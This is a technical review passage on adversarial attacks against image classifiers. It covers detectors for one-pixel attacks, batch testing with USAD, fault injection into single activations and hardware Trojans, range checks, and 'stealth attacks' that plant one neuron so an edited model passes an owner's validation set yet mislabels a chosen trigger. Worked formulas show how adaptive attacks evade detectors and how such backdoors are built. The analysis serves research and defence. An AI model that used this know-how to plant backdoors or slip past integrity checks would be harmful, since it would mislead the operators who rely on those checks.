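| p | Distance for the clean picture | Distance with one altered pixel | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
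| 1 | 614.4 | 616.7 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.54 | 5.71 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 388% |

At p = 1, the thousands of small errors together outweigh the error at the altered pixel. Raising each error to the seventh power (p = 7) makes the small ones negligible, so the altered pixel accounts for most of the total.

The same property makes the detector prone to false alarms. A speck of dust or a scanning fault that the autoencoder can't rebuild also produces a few large errors. Morshed and colleagues confirm that the detector flags such artefacts and rate its false positives as higher than those of the other methods they compare. Without knowing what share of clean pictures it flagged, we can tell little from the 100% figure about how useful it would be in a hospital. The attacks may also have been easy to catch, since many of the group's attacks on this classifier used a bright yellow pixel.

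### Other detectors for one-pixel attacks

Published figures for one-pixel defences often don't measure detection. Most of the high figures in the review by Morshed and colleagues are for methods that repair pictures or search for attacks. OPA2D's program is an exception, with a reported detection rate of at least 99%.

One of these methods removes noise from selected patches of the picture. Morshed and colleagues report that it defended CIFAR-10 pictures against one-pixel attacks 98.6% of the time, and in one comparison they list the same figure as a detection rate. But a method can repair a picture without revealing that it was attacked. Another method restored 98.7% accuracy, though its user has to tune one setting by hand. A defender could turn either method into a detector by comparing the labels before and after the repair, as with the median filter. The defender would then need to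 measure the detector's false alarm rate separately, because repairing a clean picture can also change its label.

The review also reports a detection rate above 99% for an exhaustive search on MNIST. The study's title, *AESOP: Adjustable Exhaustive Search for One-Pixel Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, suggests that it looks for pixels that would fool a network. The rate is probably the share of vulnerable pictures that the search found. That is useful to a developer testing a classifier, but not to an operator who needs to know whether an incoming picture has been altered.

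Morshed and colleagues give a much lower figure, 30.1% on CIFAR-10 with five candidate pixels, for a 2021 detector by Wang, Cai, Kim and Li. They list it among attack success rates, but it is more likely the share of attacked pictures in which the altered pixel was among the five candidates. If so, the detector did about 60 times better than chance, since five random guesses among 1,024 pixels would include the right one only 0.5% of the time. The figure would also not be comparable with the autoencoder's 100%, because finding the exact pixel is harder than noticing that a picture has been altered.

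### Testing a batch of pictures at once

*USAD* gives the most detailed results for pictures with a few altered pixels. Its detector, also called USAD, tests incoming pictures in batches, usually of 50, rather than one at a time. It checks whether each batch could plausibly come from the same source as a reference set of clean pictures that the defender keeps.

The detection method passes every picture through the classifier and records the activations of the last layer before the class scores as the picture's features. It compares these features rather than the pixels themselves, so a glaring pixel counts only to the extent that it changes them. The defender needs access to the classifier's internals but doesn't have to retrain it or know which attack to expect.

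The first statistic, the variance discrepancy (VD), measures whether the features in one group are more spread out than in the other. For two pictures whose features are a distance d apart, USAD computes the similarity exp(−d²/b²), where b sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The spread V of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its pictures, and

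VD = (V_clean − V_incoming)².

Suppose each picture has a single feature and b = 2. Three clean pictures have the values 0, 1 and 2, so their pairwise similarities are 0.78, 0.78 and 0.37, and their spread is 0.36. Three incoming pictures have the values 0, 3 and 6, so their similarities are 0.11, 0.11 and almost 0, and their spread is 0.93. VD is then (0.36 − 0.93)², or about 0.33. Because the difference is squared, a batch packed unusually tightly also gets a high VD.

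The other statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how much the features change under small disturbances. An attack often leaves a picture close to the boundary between two classes, where such disturbances can have a large effect. USAD makes 200 copies of every picture and adds random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to each copy. It then records how much each picture's features vary across its copies and which features vary together. PCD is large if these patterns differ between the clean and the incoming pictures.

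*USAD* tested whether VD and PCD measure different things, using a toy classifier with two input numbers. When the incoming points became more spread out but stayed equally far from the class boundary, VD rose from 0.0035 to 0.2178 and PCD stayed at zero. When the points moved closer to the boundary without spreading out, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD hardly changed.

USAD combines both into one score,

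T = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t,

where t contains VD and PCD, and Σ describes how the two vary, separately and together, when both groups are clean. If they vary independently, the formula becomes VD²/σ₁² + PCD²/σ₂², where σ₁ and σ₂ are their usual fluctuations. Each statistic then counts in proportion to how unusual its value is. If they tend to rise together, the formula avoids counting the same evidence twice.

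To decide whether a score is high enough for an alarm, USAD uses a permutation test:

1. It computes the score for the real split into reference pictures and incoming pictures.
2. It mixes all the pictures, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the score again.
3. It repeats the shuffle 100 times.
4. It raises the alarm if the real score lies above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

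If the incoming pictures are clean and resemble the reference set, the real split behaves like a random one. It therefore lands in the top 5%, causing a false alarm, for at most 5% of such batches.

### Results with 10 to 100 changed pixels

*USAD* tested few-pixel changes to CIFAR-10 pictures using the sPGD attack, which could change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per picture. Each batch contained 50 altered pictures. USAD and VD detected 100% of batches in nearly all settings. The rate dropped slightly in a related test that limited the total amount of change instead of the number of pixels. At the smallest limit, VD detected 97.7% of batches, while PCD alone detected 23.1%.

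These results show that the network responds clearly differently to a batch full of such pictures, even when only about 1% of the pixels in each have changed. They do not show that USAD can pick out a single altered picture. USAD can rank the pictures in a suspicious batch by how much each contributed to the score, but the 5% guarantee applies only to the batch.

The experiments also did not include one-pixel attacks. An attacker who can change ten pixels has many more options, and it is unknown whether changing only one leaves as strong a trace in the features. A one-pixel attack might be easier to detect than expected if it leaves the picture just across a class boundary, since PCD should respond to that. It might also be harder to detect, because it succeeds mostly on pictures that were already near a boundary, whose features may not have to change much.

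Tests with faint changes to every pixel suggest that detection depends on the strength of the trace. When each value could move by up to 4/255, USAD detected between 98.7% and 100% of CIFAR-10 batches, depending on the attack. At 1/255, it detected between 21.9% and 81.0%. Detection also depends on the classifier. On ImageNet at 1/255, USAD detected all batches when the classifier was a vision transformer, but only 13.5% to 74.8% when it was a ResNet-50.

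### When most of the pictures are clean

A batch of 50 altered pictures is the easiest case to detect. Real traffic would usually contain far more clean pictures than altered ones, which makes detection harder. *USAD* measured this effect with an attack that changed every value by up to 8/255, comparing each batch with a fixed reference set of 100 clean pictures. The table gives the share of batches that the detector flagged.

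| Altered pictures in the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When one picture in a batch of 50 (2%) was altered, USAD raised the alarm for 5% of batches. This is no more than its permitted false alarm rate for batches without altered pictures, so USAD was practically unable to detect a single altered picture in a batch of this size.

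Larger batches help, but only up to a point. The strength of the evidence depends roughly on

N × η², where N = nm/(n + m).

Here n is the number of reference pictures, m is the number of incoming ones, and η is the share that an attacker has altered. With 100 reference pictures, a batch of 50 gives N = 33 and a batch of 1,000 gives N = 91, so twenty times as many incoming pictures provide less than three times the evidence. If the attacker alters half the share, the defender needs four times the smaller batch's N, or 133. With 100 reference pictures, N stays below 100 however large the batch is, so the defender would have to enlarge the reference set as well.

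Batches may be better suited to catching an attacker who is still searching. If the thousands of near-identical queries from differential evolution arrive one after another, a batch of 50 could consist entirely of near-copies of one picture, with features packed much more tightly than in ordinary traffic. VD should respond to that, although a simple check for near-duplicates might catch them with less computation. *USAD* did not test this, because its experiments used only finished pictures that had already fooled the classifier.

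A video clip is also a natural batch, because it contains many frames. *USAD* compared clips of 40 clean frames with clips of 40 attacked frames and detected 81.5% of the attacked clips, with no false alarms. This result is preliminary, because the test covered 65 videos of two kinds of activity and the method ignores the order of the frames.

### When ordinary pictures look unusual

USAD tests for any difference between the incoming pictures and the reference set, and an attack is only one possible cause. If a camera sends daytime pictures for months and then starts working at night, its clean pictures may set off the alarm. The 5% limit applies only when clean pictures resemble the reference set.

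*USAD* tested both statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean pictures in the same ten classes. PCD flagged 7.77% of the clean batches and VD flagged 9.75%, up to about twice the intended rate. With thresholds that allowed only 1% false alarms on CIFAR-10.1, PCD still detected 99.57% of attacked batches and VD detected 99.93%. A defender can therefore reduce such false alarms by setting the threshold on realistic traffic, if they can collect enough of it and confirm that it is clean.

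The full test, USAD, is also slower than VD alone. For a batch of 50 images, VD took about 0.016 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on ImageNet, while USAD took 0.13 and 0.77 seconds. Most of the extra time is spent on the noisy copies. This delay may be acceptable for monitoring a website, but a self-driving car also has to wait for the batch to fill before the test can begin.

### Attackers who know about the detector

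Detectors often do worse against adaptive attacks than against attacks that ignore them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017. *USAD* cites a theoretical result by Florian Tramèr that detecting individual adversarial pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Robust classification remains difficult, so it would be surprising if a single-picture detector scored very high against both ordinary and adaptive attacks.

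Judging whole batches gives the defender more evidence but doesn't remove the problem. *USAD* compared ordinary and adaptive attacks on batches of CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacks altered every picture in each batch, changing every pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Detector | Batch of 10, ordinary attack | Batch of 10, adaptive attack | Batch of 50, ordinary attack | Batch of 50, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
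| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD is fast and did very well against ordinary attacks, but it lost most of its power against the adaptive attack on small batches. PCD was weaker against ordinary attacks but lost less power against the adaptive one. The best detector against ordinary attacks may therefore not be the best against an attacker who has studied it, which is a good reason to combine the two despite the extra time.

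A different adaptive attack, based on a method by Carlini and Wagner, was more successful. USAD detected only 44.8% of batches of 50 pictures, even though every picture was altered. PFD, a recent single-picture detector, caught none of the pictures under the same kind of attack. USAD's perfect score in the table therefore does not show how well it withstands adaptive attacks in general.

*USAD* ran these adaptive tests only with changes spread over the whole picture. Its 100% detection rate for pictures with 10 to 100 altered pixels comes from attacks that were not designed to avoid detection.

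## Changing one internal activation while the network runs

An attacker can also change one activation inside the network without altering the picture. This is the closest internal counterpart to changing one pixel. The change affects only how the network processes the current picture and leaves the stored weights intact.

### How an activation can change

Changing an activation in software takes only a few lines of code. PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks, has hooks that let a program overwrite a layer's output before the next layer receives it. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a testing tool that uses hooks to change chosen activations. But anyone who can add a hook to a running classifier can usually overwrite the final label too, so such an attacker gains little by changing an activation.

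An attacker without access to the software can disturb the chip. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) did this with electromagnetic pulses from a probe held just above a microcontroller, and separately with brief drops in its supply voltage. Their method assumes that the attacker has practised on an identical chip to learn where and when to disturb it. In the experiments, the program also signalled when the target operation began. A real device wouldn't, so timing the disturbance would be harder outside the laboratory.

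A manufacturer could also build a hardware Trojan into the chip, a small hidden circuit that overwrites activations when a particular picture comes in.

The same kind of change can happen by accident. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, list cosmic neutrons, alpha particles and electromagnetic leakage as causes of soft errors, which flip bits in memory. If the flipped bit is part of an activation, the error disappears when the network overwrites that memory for the next image.

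### The effect in the last layer

The effect is easiest to calculate in the last layer before the class scores, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a bias. Let w_yj be the weight from unit j to the correct class y, and w_cj the weight from the same unit to another class c. Raising the activation by d adds w_yj × d to the score of y and w_cj × d to the score of c. The lead of y over c therefore changes by

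(w_yj − w_cj) × d.

Nothing else in the two sums changes, so the formula is exact for a change of any size.

Suppose the correct class leads by 2.0 and the weight difference is −0.4. The activation must then rise by more than 5.0 to change the label. If it starts at 0.5, it must exceed 5.5. At 5.6, the lead is 2.0 − 0.4 × 5.1 = −0.04, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

A defender might check whether each activation stays within the range it had on clean pictures. This check detects the change if the unit's clean values stop at 4, but not if they reach 6. With a limit of 4, an attacker can raise the activation by at most 3.5 without being detected, which reduces the lead by 1.4 and leaves the label unchanged.

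Lowering an activation often achieves less. With a weight difference of +0.4, the activation would have to fall by more than 5.0 to reverse the lead, but many units replace negative numbers with zero, so their activations can't fall below zero. If such an activation starts at 0.5, it can fall by only 0.5, which reduces the lead by 0.2.

The attacker needs only one favourable combination of unit and wrong class. With 100 units and ten classes, there are 900 possible combinations, and a white-box attacker can calculate the effect of each one directly.

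### Why earlier layers are harder to predict

An activation in an earlier layer affects the scores only through later units, which can switch on or off as it changes. Suppose the correct class again leads by 2.0, but the last-layer unit now outputs h − 3, or zero if that is negative, where h is an activation in the previous layer. If h starts at 0.5, the last-layer unit is off, and raising h as far as 3 doesn't change the lead. Above 3 the lead starts to fall, and the label changes when h passes 8. The gradient at h = 0.5 is zero, so an attacker can't tell from it that a large enough increase would change the label.

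In a real network, the change also spreads to many later units, as Vargas and Su saw with one-pixel changes. Some of those units increase the lead and others reduce it.

### Random faults

Most experiments on single activations simulate random faults rather than attacks. Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit in one random activation per ImageNet picture, with 100,000 faults in each of three networks. The faults changed the label of 1.3% of correctly classified pictures on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and 1.6% on VGG-16. All the errors came from flips in the sign or exponent bits. With ten faults per picture, all in those bits, at least 32% of pictures changed label.

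On ResNet-50, the top exponent bit alone caused 96% of the errors. This bit is 0 for numbers below 2 and 1 for larger ones, so flipping it makes an activation of 0.5 enormous, like the weight of 0.5 in the earlier example, but shrinks one of 5.5 to almost zero. *TreeFI* reports an exhaustive test of ResNet8, a small CIFAR-10 network, with 9.4 million injections, in which the top exponent bit and the first three layers were the most vulnerable.

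Simulations of single-bit faults may understate the damage from real faults. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors running neural networks to a neutron beam. The error rate of YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in pictures, was 8.66 times as high as single-bit simulations had suggested. *Thales* (2022) adds that simulations usually treat every activation as equally likely to be hit, although activations that stay in the hardware longer are more exposed.

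### Deliberately chosen changes

An attacker who can choose both the unit and its new value does far better than chance. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) simulated Trojans in two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They adapted JSMA, an early attack that changes a few pixels, to change activations instead. Their version repeatedly raises the most influential activation in a chosen layer until the label changes.

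The table shows the average number of activations the attack changed, calculated from the percentages that Clements and Lao report. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the new values had no upper limit. The attack succeeded on 100% of pictures at every layer.

| Layer | MNIST, activations in layer | MNIST, activations changed | CIFAR-10, activations in layer | CIFAR-10, activations changed |
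|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 | 28,800 | 81 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 | 50,176 | 216 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 5 | 18,432 | 66 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 | 2,048 | 9 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 1.8 | 1,024 | 1.5 |
| 6 (last before the scores) | 150 | 1 | 180 | 1 |

An attack must change at least one activation, so an average of one means that a single activation was enough practically every time. This agrees with the formula, in which any unit works when d has no limit, if its weight to some wrong class is larger than its weight to the correct one.

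Limiting activation values makes the attack much harder. In another test, Clements and Lao tried to make the network give random pictures a chosen label. With an activation function that keeps every value between −1 and 1, they had to change about 12 activations in layer 6 on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 4 and 3 without the limit.

The counts in early layers may be higher than necessary, because the search moves to whichever activation looks most influential at each step and can spread the change over several. *TreeFI* found that the first layers were the most vulnerable to single faults, which suggests that one extreme value there can be enough.

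The evidence on deliberate single-activation attacks is limited. These networks are small, and the Trojans were simulated. The results also don't show how often changing one activation would work if the new value had to stay within the normal range.

Physical attacks on ordinary networks have often had to alter more than one activation. Hommes and colleagues describe laser attacks on simple networks that required 5 to 15 faults. A single electromagnetic pulse has also caused errors, for example by making the chip exit a convolution early, but such a pulse can corrupt many activations at once.

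### Switching units off and restoring them

Researchers also change activations to learn what each unit contributes. In an ablation experiment, they set a unit's output to zero and measure how much accuracy falls. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) did this with networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Removing one unit hardly changed overall accuracy, though it could lower accuracy on particular classes. Removing the five most important units for a class cut that class's accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%.

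*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing two units together from a small MNIST network could do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. It attributes the network's robustness partly to several units representing the same feature.

Ablation experiments give only weak evidence about attacks that change a single activation. Ablating a unit in a convolutional network usually sets a whole feature map to zero, and a feature map can contain thousands of activations. Ablation also tests only one new value, zero, whereas the attacks by Clements and Lao raised activations.

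Activation patching tries to restore a correct label rather than cause an error. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, tested it on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 256 pictures. They first changed each picture faintly all over, until GoogLeNet got every one wrong. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on the original picture and stored its activations.
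2. They ran it on the altered picture, but replaced one neuron's output with the stored version.
3. They measured how much of the correct class's lead over the attacker's class came back.
4. They repeated this for every neuron in the convolutional layers.

The measure is

patch effect = (L_patched − L_altered) / (L_original − L_altered),

where L is the correct class's lead in each run. It is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole lead.

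For each picture, one neuron stood out, with a patch effect about 0.20 above the average neuron's, which was close to zero in the example Rathi and Yu show. They write that patching individual neurons or circuits can recover the original label, but an effect of 0.20 is enough only if the wrong class's lead on the altered picture is less than a quarter of the correct class's lead on the original. If the correct class led by 10 on the original picture and trailed by 10 on the altered one, an effect of 0.20 would leave it trailing by 6, and the label would stay wrong. Patching small groups of connected neurons raised the average effect to 0.26.

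The best neuron (again, a whole feature map) also varied from picture to picture. Across the 256 pictures, there were 184 different best neurons, and for all but two pictures the best neuron was in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu didn't try the reverse, copying one neuron's output from the altered picture into a run on the original. That would test more directly whether a single neuron can cause the error.

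### A network prepared to react to one activation

Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor into their networks, triggered by setting one activation to 127, the highest value that the chip's 8-bit format can hold. During training, they overwrote that activation for 10% of the pictures and labelled those pictures as class 7. The trained networks still classified about 99.4% of ordinary MNIST pictures and 84% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With the activation set to 127, the networks classified all 100 test pictures as class 7.

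On the chip, an electromagnetic pulse produced the intended activation in 5.8% to 20.2% of attempts, depending on the network and the operation the pulse hit. Voltage drops produced it in at least 99.9% of attempts. Every successful fault triggered the backdoor. In one MNIST test with a 13% success rate per pulse, the median number of attempts before the first success was six. When Hommes and colleagues applied a single fault of this kind to an unmodified network, its accuracy did not change.

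They also built networks with a one-pixel trigger, so their work is the closest available comparison between one pixel and one activation. On MNIST, all four backdoor detectors they tried flagged the pixel trigger, three flagged an activation trigger in the first convolutional layer, and one flagged a trigger in the second. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were three, one and none. However, they trained a separate network for each trigger, and the CIFAR-10 network with the pixel trigger had three convolutional layers instead of five.

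### Range checks

A range check records the lowest and highest activations in each layer on clean pictures, then flags any later value outside those limits. Geissler and colleagues set the limits using 143,000 training pictures. The upper limit ranged from 1 to 45 across the layers of ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 across those of VGG-16. The table shows how the check performed against their random faults, excluding the few runs that produced invalid numbers.

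| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing faults that the check caught | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Alarms in which the fault had changed the label | 98.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |

The other alarms came from real but harmless faults, so they were not false alarms in the usual sense. The check raised no alarms on pictures without faults, but that test used only about 1,000 pictures, so the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) reports clean values beyond the limits in 5 of 50,000 cases on VGG16, or 0.01%.

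Their method, Ranger, corrects the value instead of raising an alarm. In the earlier example with a limit of 4, Ranger would cut the activation from 5.6 to 4, and the correct class would still lead by 0.6. Across several classifiers, it reduced the share of single faults that caused errors from 14.92% to 0.44%. Geissler and colleagues got better results by setting out-of-range activations to zero, which would increase the lead in the example to 2.2.

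These rates apply to random faults, which do most of their damage through very large values. An attacker who knows the limits can choose a value inside them, and neither study tested that. *DeepDyve* (2020) also shows that a threshold check can miss faults in a quantized classifier, which stores its numbers with few bits. In the 8-bit format that Hommes and colleagues attacked, no activation can exceed 127. If a layer's clean values already come close to that, a range check can catch almost nothing. Hommes and colleagues did not test a range check against their backdoor.

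### Distance checks and repeated calculation

A distance-based check measures how far activations lie from their usual values, so it can flag a value that is still within the normal range. Suppose the unit in the example averages 0.5 on clean pictures, with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 5.6 is then 5.1 standard deviations above average, which is suspicious even if clean pictures occasionally produce values as high as 6. But the check would also flag those clean pictures.

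Combining many units into one score can hide the change. One common score is the sum of the units' squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. For 100 independent units with bell-shaped distributions, this sum averages 100 on clean pictures and has a standard deviation of about 14. The altered activation adds 26, which is less than two standard deviations. Checking each unit separately would make the change easier to detect, but it would also give every clean picture 100 chances to cause a false alarm.

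*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that tracks quantiles, such as the value that 90% of a layer's activations stay below. It detects shifts in the peak or the bulk of the activations, using as few as two layers. It caught up to 98% of harmful memory and input faults, and up to 96% of its alarms were correct. Those figures would mean a false alarm rate of about 4% if half the runs in a test were faulty, or about 0.5% if one in ten were. A single activation that stays within the normal range would barely move the quantiles, so this monitor could easily miss it. *EPSILON* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each layer, because faults in early layers tend to grow as they spread.

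Altering the picture usually disturbs more of the network than changing one activation does. Kulkarni and Weng (2024) tested attacks that slightly changed the whole picture on five robust CIFAR-10 networks. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, they found that successful attacks lowered the activations most important to the correct class and raised those most important to the wrong one. Changing one activation in the last layer does not produce this pattern, because every other activation in that layer keeps its original value.

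A defender can detect a changed value, even one that looks normal, by calculating it twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues tested this on the step that copies the picture into memory, mixing different random numbers into each calculation and then removing them. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% set off an alarm and none changed a value undetected. Protecting the multiplications this way would turn one instruction into ten, and an attacker who disrupted both calculations identically could still avoid detection.

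## Editing or adding a single neuron

Computing an activation twice can reveal a temporary disturbance but not an edited neuron, because both computations use the same altered weights and give the same result. The edit stays in the model, so the attacker only has to submit an image that triggers it.

### How one neuron can pass a secret test

Suppose the owner of a classifier records its output for each picture in a secret test set, called the validation set, and later runs the set again to check that the outputs are the same. An employee who can edit the model but has never seen the set wants the model to mislabel one particular picture and still pass the check.

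Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, called this kind of change a stealth attack. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, developed the theory further and tested the attack on image classifiers. The possible attackers they consider include dishonest employees, people who share models publicly, and companies that train models for customers.

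They divide the network into two parts. The first part, Φ, turns a picture u into a list of n features, h, which are the activations of a late layer. The second part, F, turns those features into the score of one class. The attacker replaces F with an edited version, F_a. An ε-Δ stealth attack succeeds if

|F(Φ(u)) − F_a(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every picture u in the validation set, and
|F(Φ(u′)) − F_a(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′.

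The edit may therefore move the class score by at most ε on the owner's pictures and must move it by at least Δ on the trigger. Labels aren't part of the definition, so in practice Δ has to be large enough to change the trigger's label.

A single neuron is enough to do this. It adds one term to the score of the attacker's chosen class:

F_a(h) = F(h) + D ReLU(⟨h, w⟩ − b).

Here ⟨h, w⟩ is the sum of the features h, each multiplied by its weight in w, b is a threshold, and D sets the strength of the neuron's output. ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the validation pictures score at most 0.7 on ⟨h, w⟩ and the trigger scores 0.9. The attacker sets b to 0.8 and D to 50.

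| Picture | ⟨h, w⟩ | After subtracting b | After ReLU | Added to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical validation picture | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest-scoring validation picture | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

If the trigger shows a ship and "ship" leads "truck" by 4, adding 5 to the truck score makes "truck" win by 1. If "ship" led by 6, the attacker would need a D above 60. Raising D doesn't affect the validation pictures, because the neuron outputs zero on them and zero times any D is zero. With ReLU, the attack can therefore reach ε = 0, where the outputs on the owner's validation pictures exactly match the original model's.

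The attacker doesn't know that the highest validation score is 0.7, so the recipe by Tyukin and colleagues derives w and b from the trigger alone. The weights point in the direction of the trigger's features, so other pictures score highly only if their features resemble the trigger's. The attacker picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and sets b halfway between the trigger's score and γ times that score. In the example γ is 7/9, since 7/9 of 0.9 is 0.7.

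A γ closer to 1 makes a validation picture less likely to activate the neuron, but it also reduces the margin by which the trigger exceeds the threshold. At γ = 0.99 that margin would be only 0.0045, and D would have to be about 1,100 to produce the same gain of 5. Someone inspecting the weights might notice such a large number.

To make the trigger, a program picks a random direction in feature space. It then adjusts a picture step by step, following the gradient, until the picture's features have moved roughly in that direction. The starting picture can be an ordinary photograph, so the trigger may look like a slightly altered version of it.

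### Why it helps the attacker to have many features

The attack fails if the random direction is too close to the features of a validation picture. This becomes less likely as the number of features grows, which the 2020 paper proves with a simple bound.

Suppose the features of all validation pictures lie within a ball of radius 1, and the attacker draws the trigger's features at random from that ball. A given validation picture can spoil the attack only if the trigger lands in a certain smaller ball, whose radius is at most 1/(2γ), or just over half. In two dimensions, a circle with half the radius covers a quarter of the area. In three dimensions, a ball with half the radius fills an eighth of the volume, and in n dimensions it fills 1/2ⁿ. With M validation pictures, the attack therefore succeeds with a probability of at least

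1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ, which approaches 1 − M/2ⁿ as γ approaches 1.

For M = 10,000 pictures and n = 20 features, 2ⁿ is about 1.05 million and the bound is about 0.99. With only ten features, 2ⁿ is 1,024, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The owner would need more than a million validation pictures to cancel the guarantee at 20 features, and about 10³⁰ at 100 features.

The 2023 paper shows that the number of features doesn't limit the attack as strictly as this bound suggests. Its first theorem places the trigger at a chosen distance δ from the centre, as a share of the radius of the ball that contains the validation features. If the attacker can match the desired features exactly, the probability of success is at least

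1 − M × Γ(n/2) / (2√π Γ((n+1)/2)) × (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As γ and δ approach 1, the term (1 − (γδ)²) shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 1, whatever the values of n and M. The trigger then lies at the edge of the ball, and only pictures with almost identical features can set off the neuron. With δ = 1, γ = 0.999, five features and 10,000 validation pictures, the bound is above 0.99. The 2020 bound is useless in this case, because 2⁵ is only 32.

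The second theorem gives the same guarantee for triggers made from a picture the attacker has chosen. Both theorems require the attacker to know how far the validation features can lie from a reference point, which is either the centre or the chosen picture's features. The attacker does not need to know the validation pictures themselves or how many there are.

A stronger assumption is that, for every direction the program might draw, some real picture has features close to the desired ones and the program can find it. Tyukin and colleagues measure the remaining error with α, the distance between the desired and actual features divided by the length of the desired step.

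The guarantee weakens quickly as α grows. The third theorem tolerates larger errors, but it assumes that the validation pictures are random and that their features aren't too tightly clustered. Tyukin and colleagues compare the bounds for 200 features and 2,500 validation pictures, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3. For the third theorem, they allow any region of the feature space to contain up to 100 times as many pictures as it would if the pictures were spread evenly.

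| Error α | Bound for any validation set | Bound for a random validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | below 0 | 0.886 |
| 0.20 | below 0 | 0.148 |

Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that their first two bounds are not useful for their own attacks on MNIST, where the errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. In the first of these attacks, the theorem allows each validation picture up to a 15.6% chance of activating the neuron. With 2,475 validation pictures, the lower bound on the attack's probability of success is far below zero. It would be slightly below zero even with a perfect match, yet the attack worked. The theorems explain why a stealth attack can work, but only the experiments show that it does on real networks.

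### Attacks on two image datasets

Tyukin and colleagues tested planting the neuron as a new one, which changes the network's structure, and overwriting an existing one. They overwrote the neuron whose outgoing weights had the smallest total magnitude, since the network depends on it least. In the MNIST network, overwriting one neuron changes 200 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights.

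| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet with 87.56% accuracy | Small convolutional network ending in three fully connected layers |
| Features that feed the neuron | 128 | 200 |
| Validation pictures | 1,000 | 2,475 |
| Successes with an added neuron | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Successes with an overwritten neuron | no count given | 17 of 20 |

An attack counted as successful only if the neuron's output was exactly zero on every validation picture. Seven of the 20 attempts on CIFAR-10 failed because some validation pictures activated the neuron. With so few attempts, the true success rate on CIFAR-10 could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

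The lower rate on CIFAR-10 fits the theory. The neuron receives 128 features, but on average only about nine were above zero for any one picture. The attacker therefore had far fewer dimensions to use, and at n = 9 and M = 1,000 the 2020 bound is negative.

A further test on MNIST supports the same conclusion. Restricting the attack to about 35 dimensions instead of roughly 120 cut the successes to 10 of 20 with an added neuron and 8 of 20 with an overwritten one. Doubling δ, which moves the trigger's features further from those of the original picture, restored the full success rates.

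To overwrite a neuron without being noticed, the attacker needs one whose removal would barely affect the network's answers. Tyukin and colleagues tested removing each of the 128 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network separately. For 85 of them, no answers on the validation set changed, and for each of the other 43, less than 3% did. The researchers also trained 100 MNIST networks for each of several layer widths. Removing the least important neuron left all validation answers unchanged in more than 90% of the networks with 400 neurons in the layer, and in more than 60% of those with ten.

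The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to the original photographs, but the MNIST triggers looked noticeably different. Tyukin and colleagues suggest that this is because changes are easier to hide in three colour channels than in one. When they ran the MNIST triggers through the unedited networks, many received the same label as the original picture. The error comes from the edited neuron, so a trigger does not have to be an adversarial example for the unedited network.

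The experiments allowed pixel values to be any real number, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. Rounding a trigger's pixel values might change its features enough to matter, though small changes should often be harmless because the neuron responds to every picture whose features are close enough to the trigger's. In the worked example, any score above 0.8 produces some output.

### What a validation set can establish

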